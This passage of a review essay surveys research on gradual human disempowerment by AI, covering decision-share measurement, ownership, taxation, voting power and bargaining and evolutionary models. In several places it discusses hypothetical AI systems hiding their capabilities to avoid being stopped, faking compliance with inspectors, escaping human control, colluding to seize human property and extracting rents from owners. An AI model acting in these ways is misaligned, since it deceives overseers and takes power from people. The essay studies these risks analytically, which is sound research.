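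Sahoo also converts monthly losses to yearly losses incorrectly, turning 5–20% a month into 8–12% a year, then shortly afterwards equating 10–20% a month with 60–95% a year. Compounding 10–20% a month gives 72–93% a year. If the monthly figures did apply to institutions, most of their capacity would be gone within the first year, and the 9% rate would be far too low.

Sahoo's historical test uses the US federal budget. Spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which Sahoo describes as a drop from about 86% to about 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages imply a total budget of roughly $175 billion, but the actual budget is trillions of dollars. They may be shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. Even with the right denominator, the figures would show that money moved towards emergencies, not that officials lost skills because they delegated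 to AI.

The mechanism is still plausible, since people do get worse at things they stop doing. The dates deserve no weight.

### Who does the work and who sets the goals

An organization's human decision share cannot be inferred from how much work it hands to AI systems. An AI system could carry out every experiment in a laboratory while people chose all the questions, in which case the laboratory would have delegated nearly all of its work but few of its most important decisions. In another laboratory, technicians might do every experiment by hand from a plan that an AI system wrote and nobody questioned. Counting how often people intervene would not measure this share either, since an intervention might correct a file name or change the aim of the project.

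A rapid rise in AI-led work would still be a warning sign. Supervisors would have much more to oversee, which is the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe. They would probably know less about each project unless the number of supervisors or the time they spent grew in proportion.

People's goals may also shift towards what AI does well. Hila borrows the term "reverse adaptation" from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Researchers who set their own priorities might gradually come to prefer questions that AI agents can answer overnight, and they would sincerely report that they had chosen those questions themselves.

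Delegation can also help people advance their goals further than they would alone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a group must reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an agent in advance, apparently because the instructions kept them from reacting emotionally during the game. In simulations of public budgeting votes, AI delegates that had learned absent voters' preferences produced results close to those of full turnout. In both cases, people's own choices determined what the agents did.

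The same review also reports that most participants in the shared-target game said they would rather play for themselves, perhaps because the gains were so unequal. In other experiments, people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate, and preferred agents whose design let them cheat without explicitly asking for it. Someone who delegates this way sets the goal but avoids responsibility for it, so even a careful record of who gave which order could be wrong about who decided.

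### Attempts to build a disempowerment index

Counting AI use is the easiest way to measure disempowerment and probably the least useful. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all of their code have not necessarily lost any power. It proposes combining usage figures with interviews, and testing for rubber-stamping by slipping proposals that a supervisor should reject into the normal flow and counting how many are approved.

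Such a test distinguishes supervisors whose records look identical. Two supervisors might each approve 98 of every 100 AI proposals, one because the proposals are good and the other because she no longer reads them. If each is given twenty bad proposals, and one supervisor stops eighteen while the other stops one, only the first has real authority. Sahoo suggests tracking how often officials challenge AI recommendations, but this would not reveal the difference, since challenges also become rarer when the recommendations improve. A commenter below the post adds that planted errors tend to be easy and expected, and that supervisors who spot a problem may still stay silent for fear of liability.

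Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use voting theory to examine decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question if their members agree. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. On a board of five people that votes by majority, any three members form a smallest decisive coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. The three humans then have to be unanimous to outvote the AI members, who need just one human on their side.

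Moon and Boudreaux name three ways AI can reduce human agency: people can lose seats, AI systems can gain votes, or AI systems can control which options reach the people who vote. Control of the options is the hardest to see from outside. Five humans might hold all five seats while an AI system picks which three of three hundred proposals they consider, and counting the seats would not reveal this.

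Two measures of individual disempowerment would disagree about Aghion and Tirole's manager, who gets more of what she wants but controls less of it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment as what a person could have attained without an AI adviser minus what she can expect with one, both judged by her original goals. Someone who could have reached 10 alone and reaches 14 by obeying every suggestion scores −4, which counts as a gain. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) instead uses empowerment, which measures how strongly a person's own actions affect what happens next. Her empowerment falls if the same outcomes remain possible but only because an assistant brings them about.

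Another problem is that people may have influence without understanding how to use it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Pressing any button would have enormous effects, but the person could not use the remote to get a particular outcome.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a broader composite index, modelled on indices such as the UN's Human Development Index. It would compare the power of groups of people and institutions that shape AI, including technology companies and civil society, but leave out any power held by the algorithms themselves. It could therefore show power moving from the public to a few companies, but not decisions moving from those companies' managers to their AI systems. Kim and colleagues have so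 far set out the concept and a procedure for asking experts what to include, and the index has no values yet. Duvenaud mentions another project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which aims to track how much agency people are losing over time.

Any such index would change behaviour once it affected policy. The follow-up post to *Gradual Disempowerment* lists this as an open problem, along with the possibility that governments may have their own reasons to reduce human influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. An organization could meet that requirement by hiring people to sign whatever the AI system proposes. Sahoo warns of a similar problem he calls legitimacy laundering, in which a formal channel for human objections makes further delegation look acceptable even if the objections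 almost never succeed. A minimum based on planted errors would be harder to meet with signatures alone, because the signers would have to catch the errors.

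## Influence through ownership, taxes and votes without human-run organizations

If every organization delegated as much as it could to AI systems, those systems would set all goals, spending and staffing, and no human-run organizations would be left. People might still own the firms, tax them and elect the government that regulates them. A retired couple living on an index fund is already in a somewhat similar position, since their income comes from companies they take no part in running.

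### Investing as AI-run firms do

The best-known argument that people could keep their share of influence is in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano assumes that whatever an AI with its own goals might do to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. For example, if such AI systems buy chip factories, people can have their own AI systems buy chip factories too. Under this assumption, people who start with 90% of the world's wealth would end up with about 90% of the influence, even if they understood very little of what their AI systems were doing.

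The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The analogy to the economy is much looser, and Christiano says he meant the idea as an assumption within a longer argument.

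*Machine intelligence and capital* gives a reason why ownership might protect people's share better after automation than before. A worker can leave and take the skills her employer taught her, whereas someone who builds a machine can keep both the machine and what it earns. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar argument that if all investors have equally good AI advisers, they all earn the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when automation arrived.

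In a comment on Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai objects that people make mistakes about their own interests, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, especially if rivals exploit them. Christiano replies that an owner can give her AI very broad instructions. She could tell it to earn money and keep the resulting business and its profits under her control, without saying what kind of business to start. But he worries that many people will hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

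Making AI systems obedient may also reduce people's returns, and it matters a great deal whether the reduction is temporary or permanent. If all wealth earns 20% a year and people lose one year's growth while they make their systems trustworthy, they fall 17% behind other owners and then keep pace. If obedience instead permanently lowers their return from 20% to 19%, their wealth relative to other owners' halves every 83 years.

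### What consumption does to the share

People also have to live on their wealth, while an AI-run owner could reinvest everything. Suppose all wealth earns 20% a year and humans spend 3% of what they held at the start of each year. After a year, $100 of human wealth has become $117, and $100 belonging to the other owners has become $120. The ratio between the two falls by 2.5% a year, so it halves in

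ln 2 / ln(1.20/1.17) ≈ 27 years

By then humans are about 69 times richer than when they started, but the other owners are about 137 times richer. If humans began with 90% of all wealth, they would have half of it after 87 years and a tenth after 174.

This decline happens because human spending rises in proportion to human wealth. If people with $100 spent a fixed $3 a year, $15 invested at 20% would pay for it forever. The other $85 would grow as fast as anyone else's money, so they would never fall more than 15% behind. The same calculation works for spending that starts at $3 and grows.

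| Annual growth in spending | Part of the $100 that pays for it | Wealth relative to other owners, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15 | 85% |
| 10% | $30 | 70% |
| 15% | $60 | 40% |
| 17% | $100 | 0% |

Christiano argues that owners who care less about the long term give AI systems only a one-time advantage. This holds in the first three rows but not in the last, where humans always spend 3% of their wealth. People could double their spending about every seven years and still keep 70% of their relative position. But after a century they would be spending less than a thousandth of one percent of their wealth each year, and most families seem unlikely to show such restraint.

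Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), apply similar reasoning to differences among humans. They argue that accumulation used to limit itself. As capital piled up, its return fell and wages rose, because a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Once machines can operate without workers, this limit disappears, and nearly everything eventually belongs to those who start out richest, save the most and take roughly the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth. Charitable foundations could be among them, since US law requires them to spend only about 5% of their assets each year, which would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

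In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but not AI systems. He expects that if the law let AI systems own capital, those instructed to maximize returns would end up with all of it.

### How AI systems could come to own capital

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that even if humans own everything at the start, wealth would pass to other owners because human owners could not capture all the value their capital creates.

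For example, suppose humans own all the computers and rent them to ten independent AI-run firms. One firm could pay at most $10 for a computer, the next $20, and so on up to $100. If the owners must charge everyone the same price, no price earns them more than $50. Six firms pay it, and the owners collect $300. But the computers are worth $450 to those six firms, which keep the other $150 and can invest it. To collect everything, the owners would have to know each firm's limit. Millidge points out that feudal landlords came close to collecting everything because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, whereas new industries are hard for outsiders to value.

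He also doubts that people could solve the problem by buying a share of everything. Index funds hold established companies, but in a technological revolution most of the growth goes to new ones. Some of these need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the stock. If newcomers take 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners still hold half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners in today's economy probably capture less than half of new value. If newcomers took half in every round, the original owners would hold 0.1% after ten rounds, and faster growth would shorten the time between rounds.

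His historical example is the European aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within one or two centuries it was a minor force. In the comments on a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader says that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average, and another replies that most of the nobility is gone and that people notice only the survivors. Even if the first reader is right, the heirs no longer control their countries.

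The analogy is incomplete, because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were human, so humans as a group still owned everything. Wealth passes from humans to AI systems only if those systems can own property, or can control it so completely that the legal owner hardly matters. Trammell and Patel expect that AI entrepreneurs will themselves be capital that somebody owns. In that case, the $150 in the computer example goes to the AI-run firms' human shareholders. Another LessWrong reader similarly argues that if AI that reliably serves its owners is as competitive as any other, humans would be like aristocrats who held some percentage of the capital and also had the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

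Much therefore depends on whether the law lets AI systems own things. Mowshowitz thinks that denying them ownership would make it very difficult for them to operate and trade, but that allowing it would eventually give them all the capital. Trading without ownership looks manageable, since human fund managers trade billions of dollars that belong to other people. Millidge would prevent AI populations from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently of humans. He sees little commercial reason to build such systems, but a LessWrong reader objects that employers would pay more for an AI that can pursue long-term goals.

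### Who would enforce human property rights

The economist Robin Hanson gave the classic argument for relying on property in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time without sharing the machines' values if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans.

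Mowshowitz answers that AI systems could respect one another's property while jointly taking what belongs to humans. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power. A shared law would deter it only if taking human property also endangered some of the AI systems, for instance because the weaker ones feared they would be next. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law when dealing with a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

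Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more worried about the state that enforces the law. One of them develops this in a comment below Trammell and Patel's essay, expecting states to need fewer human officials, soldiers and police, and revolts to become harder, at about the same time as labour's share of income falls. Elections would then be almost the only protection property owners had against a government whose robot police would evict anyone on its orders.

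Trammell and Patel grant that democracy would not survive full automation by default, but think people could preserve it, perhaps by keeping some ability to cause damage after they are no longer needed for production. Millidge expects people to keep political power after they lose economic power, at least on Earth, and to use it to get some of the surplus through the welfare state. He therefore disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how long governments will keep serving citizens they no longer need. Neither side has much evidence, because modern states have always needed many of their citizens.

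Economic models rarely help with this question. The follow-up post to *Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes many of them for treating property rights as axiomatic, and predicts that these rights will not hold by default. It suggests studying how the British aristocracy lost power with little bloodshed, and why Norway, despite its oil, did not become a state that lives off its resources and neglects its citizens. The consumption example above also assumes that property rights hold. Humans in that example lose their share slowly through spending, but a single change in the law could take it from them in a year.

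### Unequal ownership and redistribution

Even if human property were completely secure, most people would have little of it. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. If dividends averaged $1,000 per household, households in the top 1% would get about $54,000 each on average, and those in the bottom half about $20. Many poorer families have their savings in a house, which Trammell and Patel think is about the worst investment for an automated economy. The fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

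Humans could keep a high share of wealth while a few families own nearly everything. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on life after AI can do all human work, warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste, whose members would have less reason to care about everyone else.

A small tax could be enough to maintain the human share of wealth. In the example where humans spend 3% of their wealth each year, a government could hold their share at 10% by moving 0.3% of the other owners' wealth to humans every year. The required rate is 3% times the human share, so holding it at 50% would take 1.5%. The tax of more than half of AI earnings that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends would be far more than enough. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax could make every existing human rich, provided that humans still control the state that collects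 it, but says that without this control, whatever they receive is charity.

Trammell and Patel think democracies would find redistribution easier to justify after full automation, because they would no longer need to reward people for working hard. Collecting the tax would be harder, because robot factories can go anywhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. She would have twice as much capital there after around a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Land cannot move, but they estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of total income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise.

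In Wossnig's simulation, a wealth tax reduces inequality far more than an income tax that pays for a basic income. The wealth tax cuts the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has all of it, from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while the income tax barely changes it. When foreigners own the AI, however, about 70% of the country's capital gradually passes to owners abroad, where a tax on residents' wealth does not apply. Taxing AI revenue where the AI firms earn it works better in that case. An AI system that owned itself would pose a similar problem if the law taxed only human residents, and the same remedy might work. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, which depend on one model's assumptions.

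Taxes that give people enough to live on may leave them with no say in what the economy produces. One critic, Tom Holden, argues that governments should tax consumption because differences in what people consume matter more than differences in wealth. Trammell and Patel reply that a flat consumption tax would still let capital become completely concentrated. If people want to share control of production as well as its proceeds, governments have to redistribute the capital itself. Trammell and Patel also consider a state that owns all the capital and lets AI entrepreneurs compete to use it. Citizens would receive cash and vote, but would not take part in production decisions.

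### Shares of votes and shares of power

The power of people who hold voting shares can be much greater or smaller than their percentage of the votes. For example, a company might have 100 votes and require 51 to pass a motion. Shareholders A and B have 49 votes each, and C has 2. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often each shareholder is critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without that shareholder.

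| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| B and C | 51 | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | none |

Each shareholder is critical two times out of six, so each has a third of the power. C, with 2 votes, has as much power as A, with 49. But if A and B agree always to vote together, they have 98 votes, so C is never critical and has no power, even though it still has 2% of the votes.

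A large human stake could lose its power in the same way. If humans hold 49% of a company's votes and two separate AI-run funds hold 49% and 2%, humans have a third of the power as long as the funds vote independently. If the funds vote together, they have a 51% majority and humans have no power. Millidge expects AI systems to coordinate more easily than people do. Humans with 51% would have all the power if they voted together, but small shareholders rarely do, and someone who owns a tiny share of every company has little reason to study any of them. If these shareholders let an AI-run fund vote for them, their power passes to the fund.

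National elections are safer in this respect as long as only humans can vote, because AI systems then have no votes to combine. Moon and Boudreaux warn that AI systems could still influence which proposals reach the ballot.

Owners also have to know what their managers are doing. An agency rent is what a manager can keep because the owner cannot fully check her work. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* discusses the worry that AI systems could grow rich from such rents. If AI managers kept 1% of human wealth each year on top of the 3% that humans spend, human wealth relative to that of other owners would halve in about 20 years instead of 27. AI managers that reliably served their owners would take no such rent, but owners would need some way to tell whether their managers were reliable.

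### What owners would need in order to decide

Shareholders who set a company's goals, spending and staffing would make it human-run again. Owners could have a more limited influence if they left nearly everything to the AI managers but could still forbid particular actions or replace the managers. For example, a pension fund's members might own 60% of an AI-run freight company and want it to stop buying farmland for depots.

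The members first have to find out about the purchases, which requires accounts checked by someone other than the company's managers. If the auditors are AI systems too, the members need a way to test them, perhaps with planted errors like those proposed for human supervisors. Next, they have to be able to instruct the fund on how to vote, and the vote has to bind the company. If the managers ignore it, the members need another AI system that can run the company and does not share its predecessor's aims. They also need physical and legal control of the computers and bank accounts to make the switch. Finally, a court has to take their side against a very rich company, and the police have to obey the court.

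Receiving dividends requires much less. The company only has to recognize the members' claim and keep paying, which it might do for decades because the payments are small relative to its profits. The members could therefore keep receiving dividends long after they had lost the ability to stop the depots, and they might not discover that loss until they tried to stop them.

The fund also has to own part of whatever replaces the freight company. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their savings and for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. They also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. Anyone could then buy a share of the most valuable new capital, but the few AI systems running those companies would become very hard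 to dismiss.

Competition limits how much owners can interfere in any of these arrangements. If the freight company has to wait a month for its members to approve each land purchase and its rivals do not, the rivals get the best sites. The members would be financially better off giving up their veto, and so would the owners of every other company in the same position. A law requiring all freight companies to get their owners' approval would remove this pressure within one country, but companies based elsewhere could still move faster.

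## Whether a small human sector has leverage and can last

A sector that produces 1% of an economy's output can have a great deal of influence if the other 99% would stop without it. In the small economy at the start, the people who maintained substations had this kind of leverage and the hairdressers had none. The measure θ in that example comes from a bargaining model of November 2026, which Mohseni uses to work out how long such leverage lasts as AI depends less on people.

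### What human help is worth to AI

In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans receive a share x, and the AI uses the rest for its own goals. The AI is fully productive only if x is at least x̄, the share needed to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans receive less than x̄, their contributions stop and the AI's productivity drops to a fraction θ of its full level, where θ measures the AI's independence from humans.

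Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had all the resources. AI raises s, so people can live equally well on less. They reach their old level of welfare when sx equals 1, so the share that restores it is

x_h = 1/s

Suppose s is 100 and x̄ is 0.2. One percent of resources would then restore people's pre-AI welfare, but keeping their work and institutions going would take 20%. The table shows the AI's output, assuming it could make 100 units with all the resources and full human help.

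| Human share | AI output at θ = 0.7 | AI output at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 90 |
| 1% | 69.3 | 89.1 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 70 | 70 |

At θ = 0.7, an AI that doesn't care about humans still gains by giving them anything from 20% to just under 30% of its resources. At θ = 0.9, it prefers to keep everything, because human help would raise its productivity by a ninth but sustaining the helpers would take a fifth of its resources. Giving people the 1% they need to live as before would make the AI only 0.9 units worse off, but it would get nothing in return, because people can't maintain their institutions on 1%.

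In general, both sides can gain from trade only while

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

which means below 0.8 in this case. The AI's capability does not appear in the condition, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with human help and without it. Even an enormously capable AI would keep trading if it still relied on people for half of its productivity.

A human sector that costs less to sustain can last longer. If x̄ were 5%, trade would remain worthwhile until θ reached 0.95. However, the model treats humans as a single unit, and a real AI-run economy might pay its substation engineers well and cut off everyone else.

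### Who collects the value of human help

While trade lasts in this example, people are much better off than before AI, since the 20% that keeps them working is twenty times what they need. Mohseni also follows a less favorable path, where s is 3 and x̄ is 5%, so people need a third of all resources to live as well as before. An AI with enough bargaining power offers them only the 5% that keeps them working, unless they would do better by refusing to deal with it. At 5%, their welfare is 22% of its pre-AI level. The AI's bargaining power here grows along with its independence, and people drop below their pre-AI welfare when θ is only about 0.34. At that point, the AI would still lose two thirds of its productivity without them.

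Competition among AI systems helps people up to a point. If several systems bid for human help and people can work with only one, the bids rise until the winner would gain nothing, at a human share of 1 − θ. At θ = 0.7, people get 30% instead of the 20% they might otherwise have to accept. At θ = 0.9, no system would bid more than 10%, which is too little to keep people working, so none bids. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

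Competition among humans reduces their leverage. Suppose five human-run firms can each maintain the substations. If they all ask a high price, any one of them can win the contract by asking slightly less, and the price falls until the winner is no better off than without the contract. This happens no matter how badly the AI-run organizations need their substations. A coalition that controlled all five firms could ask for much more, so a large number of human-run organizations can be a sign of weak leverage.

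People who control something essential may not share the proceeds. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5% of the population controls the AI's computing supply and stays above its pre-AI welfare until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for anyone. The rest of the population already depends on the AI's goodwill at θ = 0.5. The gap arises because the calculation assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. It doesn't establish either assumption, though both seem plausible because ordinary workers are easier to replace.

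### Threats and promises

People who contribute nothing may still have leverage if they can cause damage, and a small human sector needs to threaten only a small amount of it. In the worked case, a fully independent AI (θ = 1) would accept leaving humans slightly more than the 1% they need if humans could otherwise destroy a larger share of its potential output.

But the threat has to grow with the AI's capability. If people can destroy 2 units and the AI can make 100, people can protect a 1% share. If the AI's capability rises tenfold and people can still destroy only 2 units, they can protect 0.2%. That would be enough only if AI had also made people's resources at least five times as productive. The AI also has a reason to remove the threat, since it would do better without the humans who pose it.

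While people still have leverage, they could use it to secure good terms for later, for instance by refusing to allow more independent AI unless it guaranteed them a share. But an AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. In Mohseni's example, this leads people to halt development in 65% of the later situations he considers if the AI doesn't care about them, even though both sides would have preferred an enforceable deal. A commitment device would solve the problem if it could bind an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces the commitment.

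People also have to know when their leverage is about to run out. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI benefits from appearing less capable, whether or not it cares about them. All highly capable systems hide their abilities under certain conditions, including that they lose little by hiding and are not too common. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still comes from people, as well as what AI can do. This seems a sensible addition to the proposed disempowerment indices, since it may be harder for an AI system to disguise who maintains its power supply than to fail a test on purpose.

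### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once AI no longer needs or fears people, their welfare depends on what it wants. Mohseni represents its care for humans by α, from 0 to 1. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times human welfare. If it has all the bargaining power, it gives people resources until a little more would cost it more in output than it values the improvement in their welfare. People end up exactly at their pre-AI welfare when

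α = κ / (κ + s/e)

where κ is the output the AI could get from all the resources at full productivity, and e is about 2.718. They end up above it when α is higher.

| AI capability κ | Required α if s stays at 100 | Required α if s grows with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

In the middle column, the AI keeps finding more valuable uses for each unit of resources while human needs stay the same, so it leaves people even 1% of resources only if it cares almost exclusively about them. In the last column, people learn to live on less as fast as the AI finds new uses, so the required level of concern stays the same. Only the trends are meaningful, because the value of α depends on the units for output and welfare.

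Mohseni calls the assumption behind the middle column the premise of insatiable goals, and concedes that it could be false. He defends it by pointing out that technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. He also agrees with a critic that an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm people who only want to consume.

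People who also want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy. Suppose half of human welfare comes from control, the AI's limited goal is fully met, and no gain in consumption would make up for losing all control. If full control lets people correct the AI a quarter of the time, α must be at least 0.33, rising to 0.6 if they can correct it three quarters of the time. The AI loses more when correction is more effective, so it has to care more about people to accept it. It may therefore be easier to get an indifferent AI to accept a comfortable human sector than a human sector whose decisions count.

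### Competition against AI that leaves people a share

An AI that cares about people also has to compete with AI that doesn't. Suppose AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and caring systems leave 1% of theirs to humans. Systems that leave nothing will then spread faster unless penalties take at least 1% of their resources on average. Monitors who catch one offender in ten and take a fifth of its resources impose an average penalty of 2%, which is enough. If caring systems left humans 20%, the average penalty would have to be at least 20%, so on this account a small human share is easier to protect than a large one.

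The protection is weaker if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. With a penalty that starts at 2%, once uncaring systems make up more than half of the population, too few honest monitors remain to catch them, and the uncaring systems take over.

One generous AI can't solve the problem by supporting humanity on its own. If several systems give to people, the most generous give up everything before the less generous give anything. Those that keep their resources grow, and Mohseni proves that if even one system with resources cares too little about people, human welfare eventually falls back to its pre-AI level or below.

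The argument depends heavily on its assumption about how AI spreads. At present, companies and customers decide which systems to copy, and they may well prefer one that treats people well. Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a system or customers leave it. The argument therefore implies trouble only if those decisions stop depending on how systems treat people, or if developers and customers lose control over them.

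Lo and Zhao (2026) find in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that harsh penalties can backfire. Suppose helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and inspectors are wrong one time in ten. Honest helpers outgrow every alternative only if the penalty for failing an inspection is between about 12% and 56% of an AI's growth. If the penalty is weaker, AIs that ignore people outgrow them. If it is stronger, mistaken inspections slow honest AIs so much that those faking compliance overtake them.

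### AI that relies on people for repairs

Lo and Zhao also ask whether dependence on humans could produce helpful AI without anyone designing it to be. In their model, AI systems belong to lineages whose members share the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all at once. Normally, a system that spends some of its resources helping people reproduces more slowly than one that spends everything on copying itself. But after a shared failure, people choose which systems to restore, and they favour those that helped.

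Helping then works like insurance. If people restore only the systems that helped them, a lineage with no helpers and no way to repair itself dies out at the first failure. A lineage where every system helps may grow too slowly between failures. The percentage of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest growth over the long run is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − t + R) / (2t − 1)

where p is the chance of a failure in each period and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability t and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − t. R is the AI's own repair capacity divided by the human one. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helpful behaviour at all.

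With p at 2%, c at 10%, perfect judgement and no self-repair, selection favours helping 20% of the time. This drops to about 15% if people judge correctly 95% of the time, and to zero below about 86% accuracy. Self-repair also reduces helping. With perfect judgement, a lineage helps about 10% of the time if its own repair capacity is a tenth of the human one, and never helps if that capacity exceeds about a fifth of the human one.

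Lo and Zhao's result requires people to reward the helpful systems in particular. How much good those systems do for people in general doesn't affect the result. If they make society richer and a richer society keeps the power grid running, every lineage benefits, including those that never helped. In this respect the result requires more than Mohseni's, which treats the AI as a single bargaining party with no rivals to share the benefit.

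Growth can undermine the arrangement even if technology stays the same. If people can repair only a fixed amount while the number of AI systems grows, less human help is available per system, and self-repair becomes relatively more important. In the example with 10% helpful behaviour, slightly more than doubling the number of AI systems would reduce helpful behaviour to zero. A human repair business could have as many customers as before and still lose its influence on how AI behaves.

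People may also stop judging carefully. Someone who checks which AI systems deserve restoration bears the burden of checking, while everyone benefits from the resulting good behaviour. If the benefits are fully shared, those who check have fewer descendants in the model and eventually disappear. This part is less convincing, since real societies can tax everyone to hire careful inspectors.

### Helpful behaviour that is too rare to save people

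Selection can favour some helpful AI behaviour but too little for humans to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth and other AI activity slows it down. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If helpful and harmful acts have equally large effects, and those effects can grow without limit, human survival eventually requires at least half of AI activity to be helpful. If selection favours only 10% helpful activity, and the AI population can outgrow the human population without human repairs, the human population declines to zero, even though AI lineages may remain somewhat helpful throughout.

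The outcome is different if AI cannot restore itself at all. Suppose human repair capacity shrinks to zero as the population does, and there is a limit to how strongly AI can affect human growth. As people decline, they can restore fewer systems, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The harm to people then fades, and their numbers can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population does not tend to zero in this case, even if AI behaviour never becomes helpful enough to let it grow steadily. However, the population in their model can be any positive number, however small, so the proof does not rule out very deep declines. A real population of a few hundred might die out in an epidemic before the next AI failure allowed it to recover.

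Chance can affect whether people survive if AI can repair itself but still benefits from human help. The more people there are, the more repairs they can offer, which encourages helpful AI behaviour and further human growth. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of AI failures. In 52% of them, AI behaviour became helpful enough to sustain people within ten human generations. Frequent early failures helped by limiting AI growth while the human population was still increasing. The 52% figure depends on invented parameters, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

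Their criterion for successful coexistence is the number of humans, which does not measure human influence. Ten billion people who decided nothing and owned nothing would meet it. Population is not a reliable measure of welfare either, since birth rates have fallen in most rich countries. The result about repairs is therefore reassuring about extinction, but it does not show whether the survivors could get anything in exchange for their work.

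### Buyers who bid up land and energy

A niche can close even if its customers stay loyal and no AI-run firm ever enters it. In an earlier example, 25 human-run firms had a combined operating profit of 1,250 and fixed costs of 50 each. If AI-run buyers elsewhere in the economy bid up rents and energy prices until each firm's fixed costs are 500, only two firms can survive, even though customers spend as much as before. If each firm's fixed costs rise above 1,250, none can survive. People who own the premises may become rich as the niche closes, so the human resource share could even rise.

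*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how competition with AI for resources could lead to absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs even in a rich economy. AI systems that get more out of land, energy and raw materials can pay more for them, so necessities may become unaffordable even as total output grows. The paper adds that an economy built around AI may stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people rely on, so someone with money for food might have no way to get it delivered.

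A buyer can price people out of the resources they live on without attacking them or taking their property by force. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off than before if an independent AI could get what it wanted without using anything of theirs, but that condition fails when the AI bids against them for those resources.

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that people will have nothing to sell, which Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases on comparative advantage. This means being better at one task relative to the other things one could do, so even someone who is worse than everyone at everything has a comparative advantage at something. In his example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 as an electrical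 engineer. Using it for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

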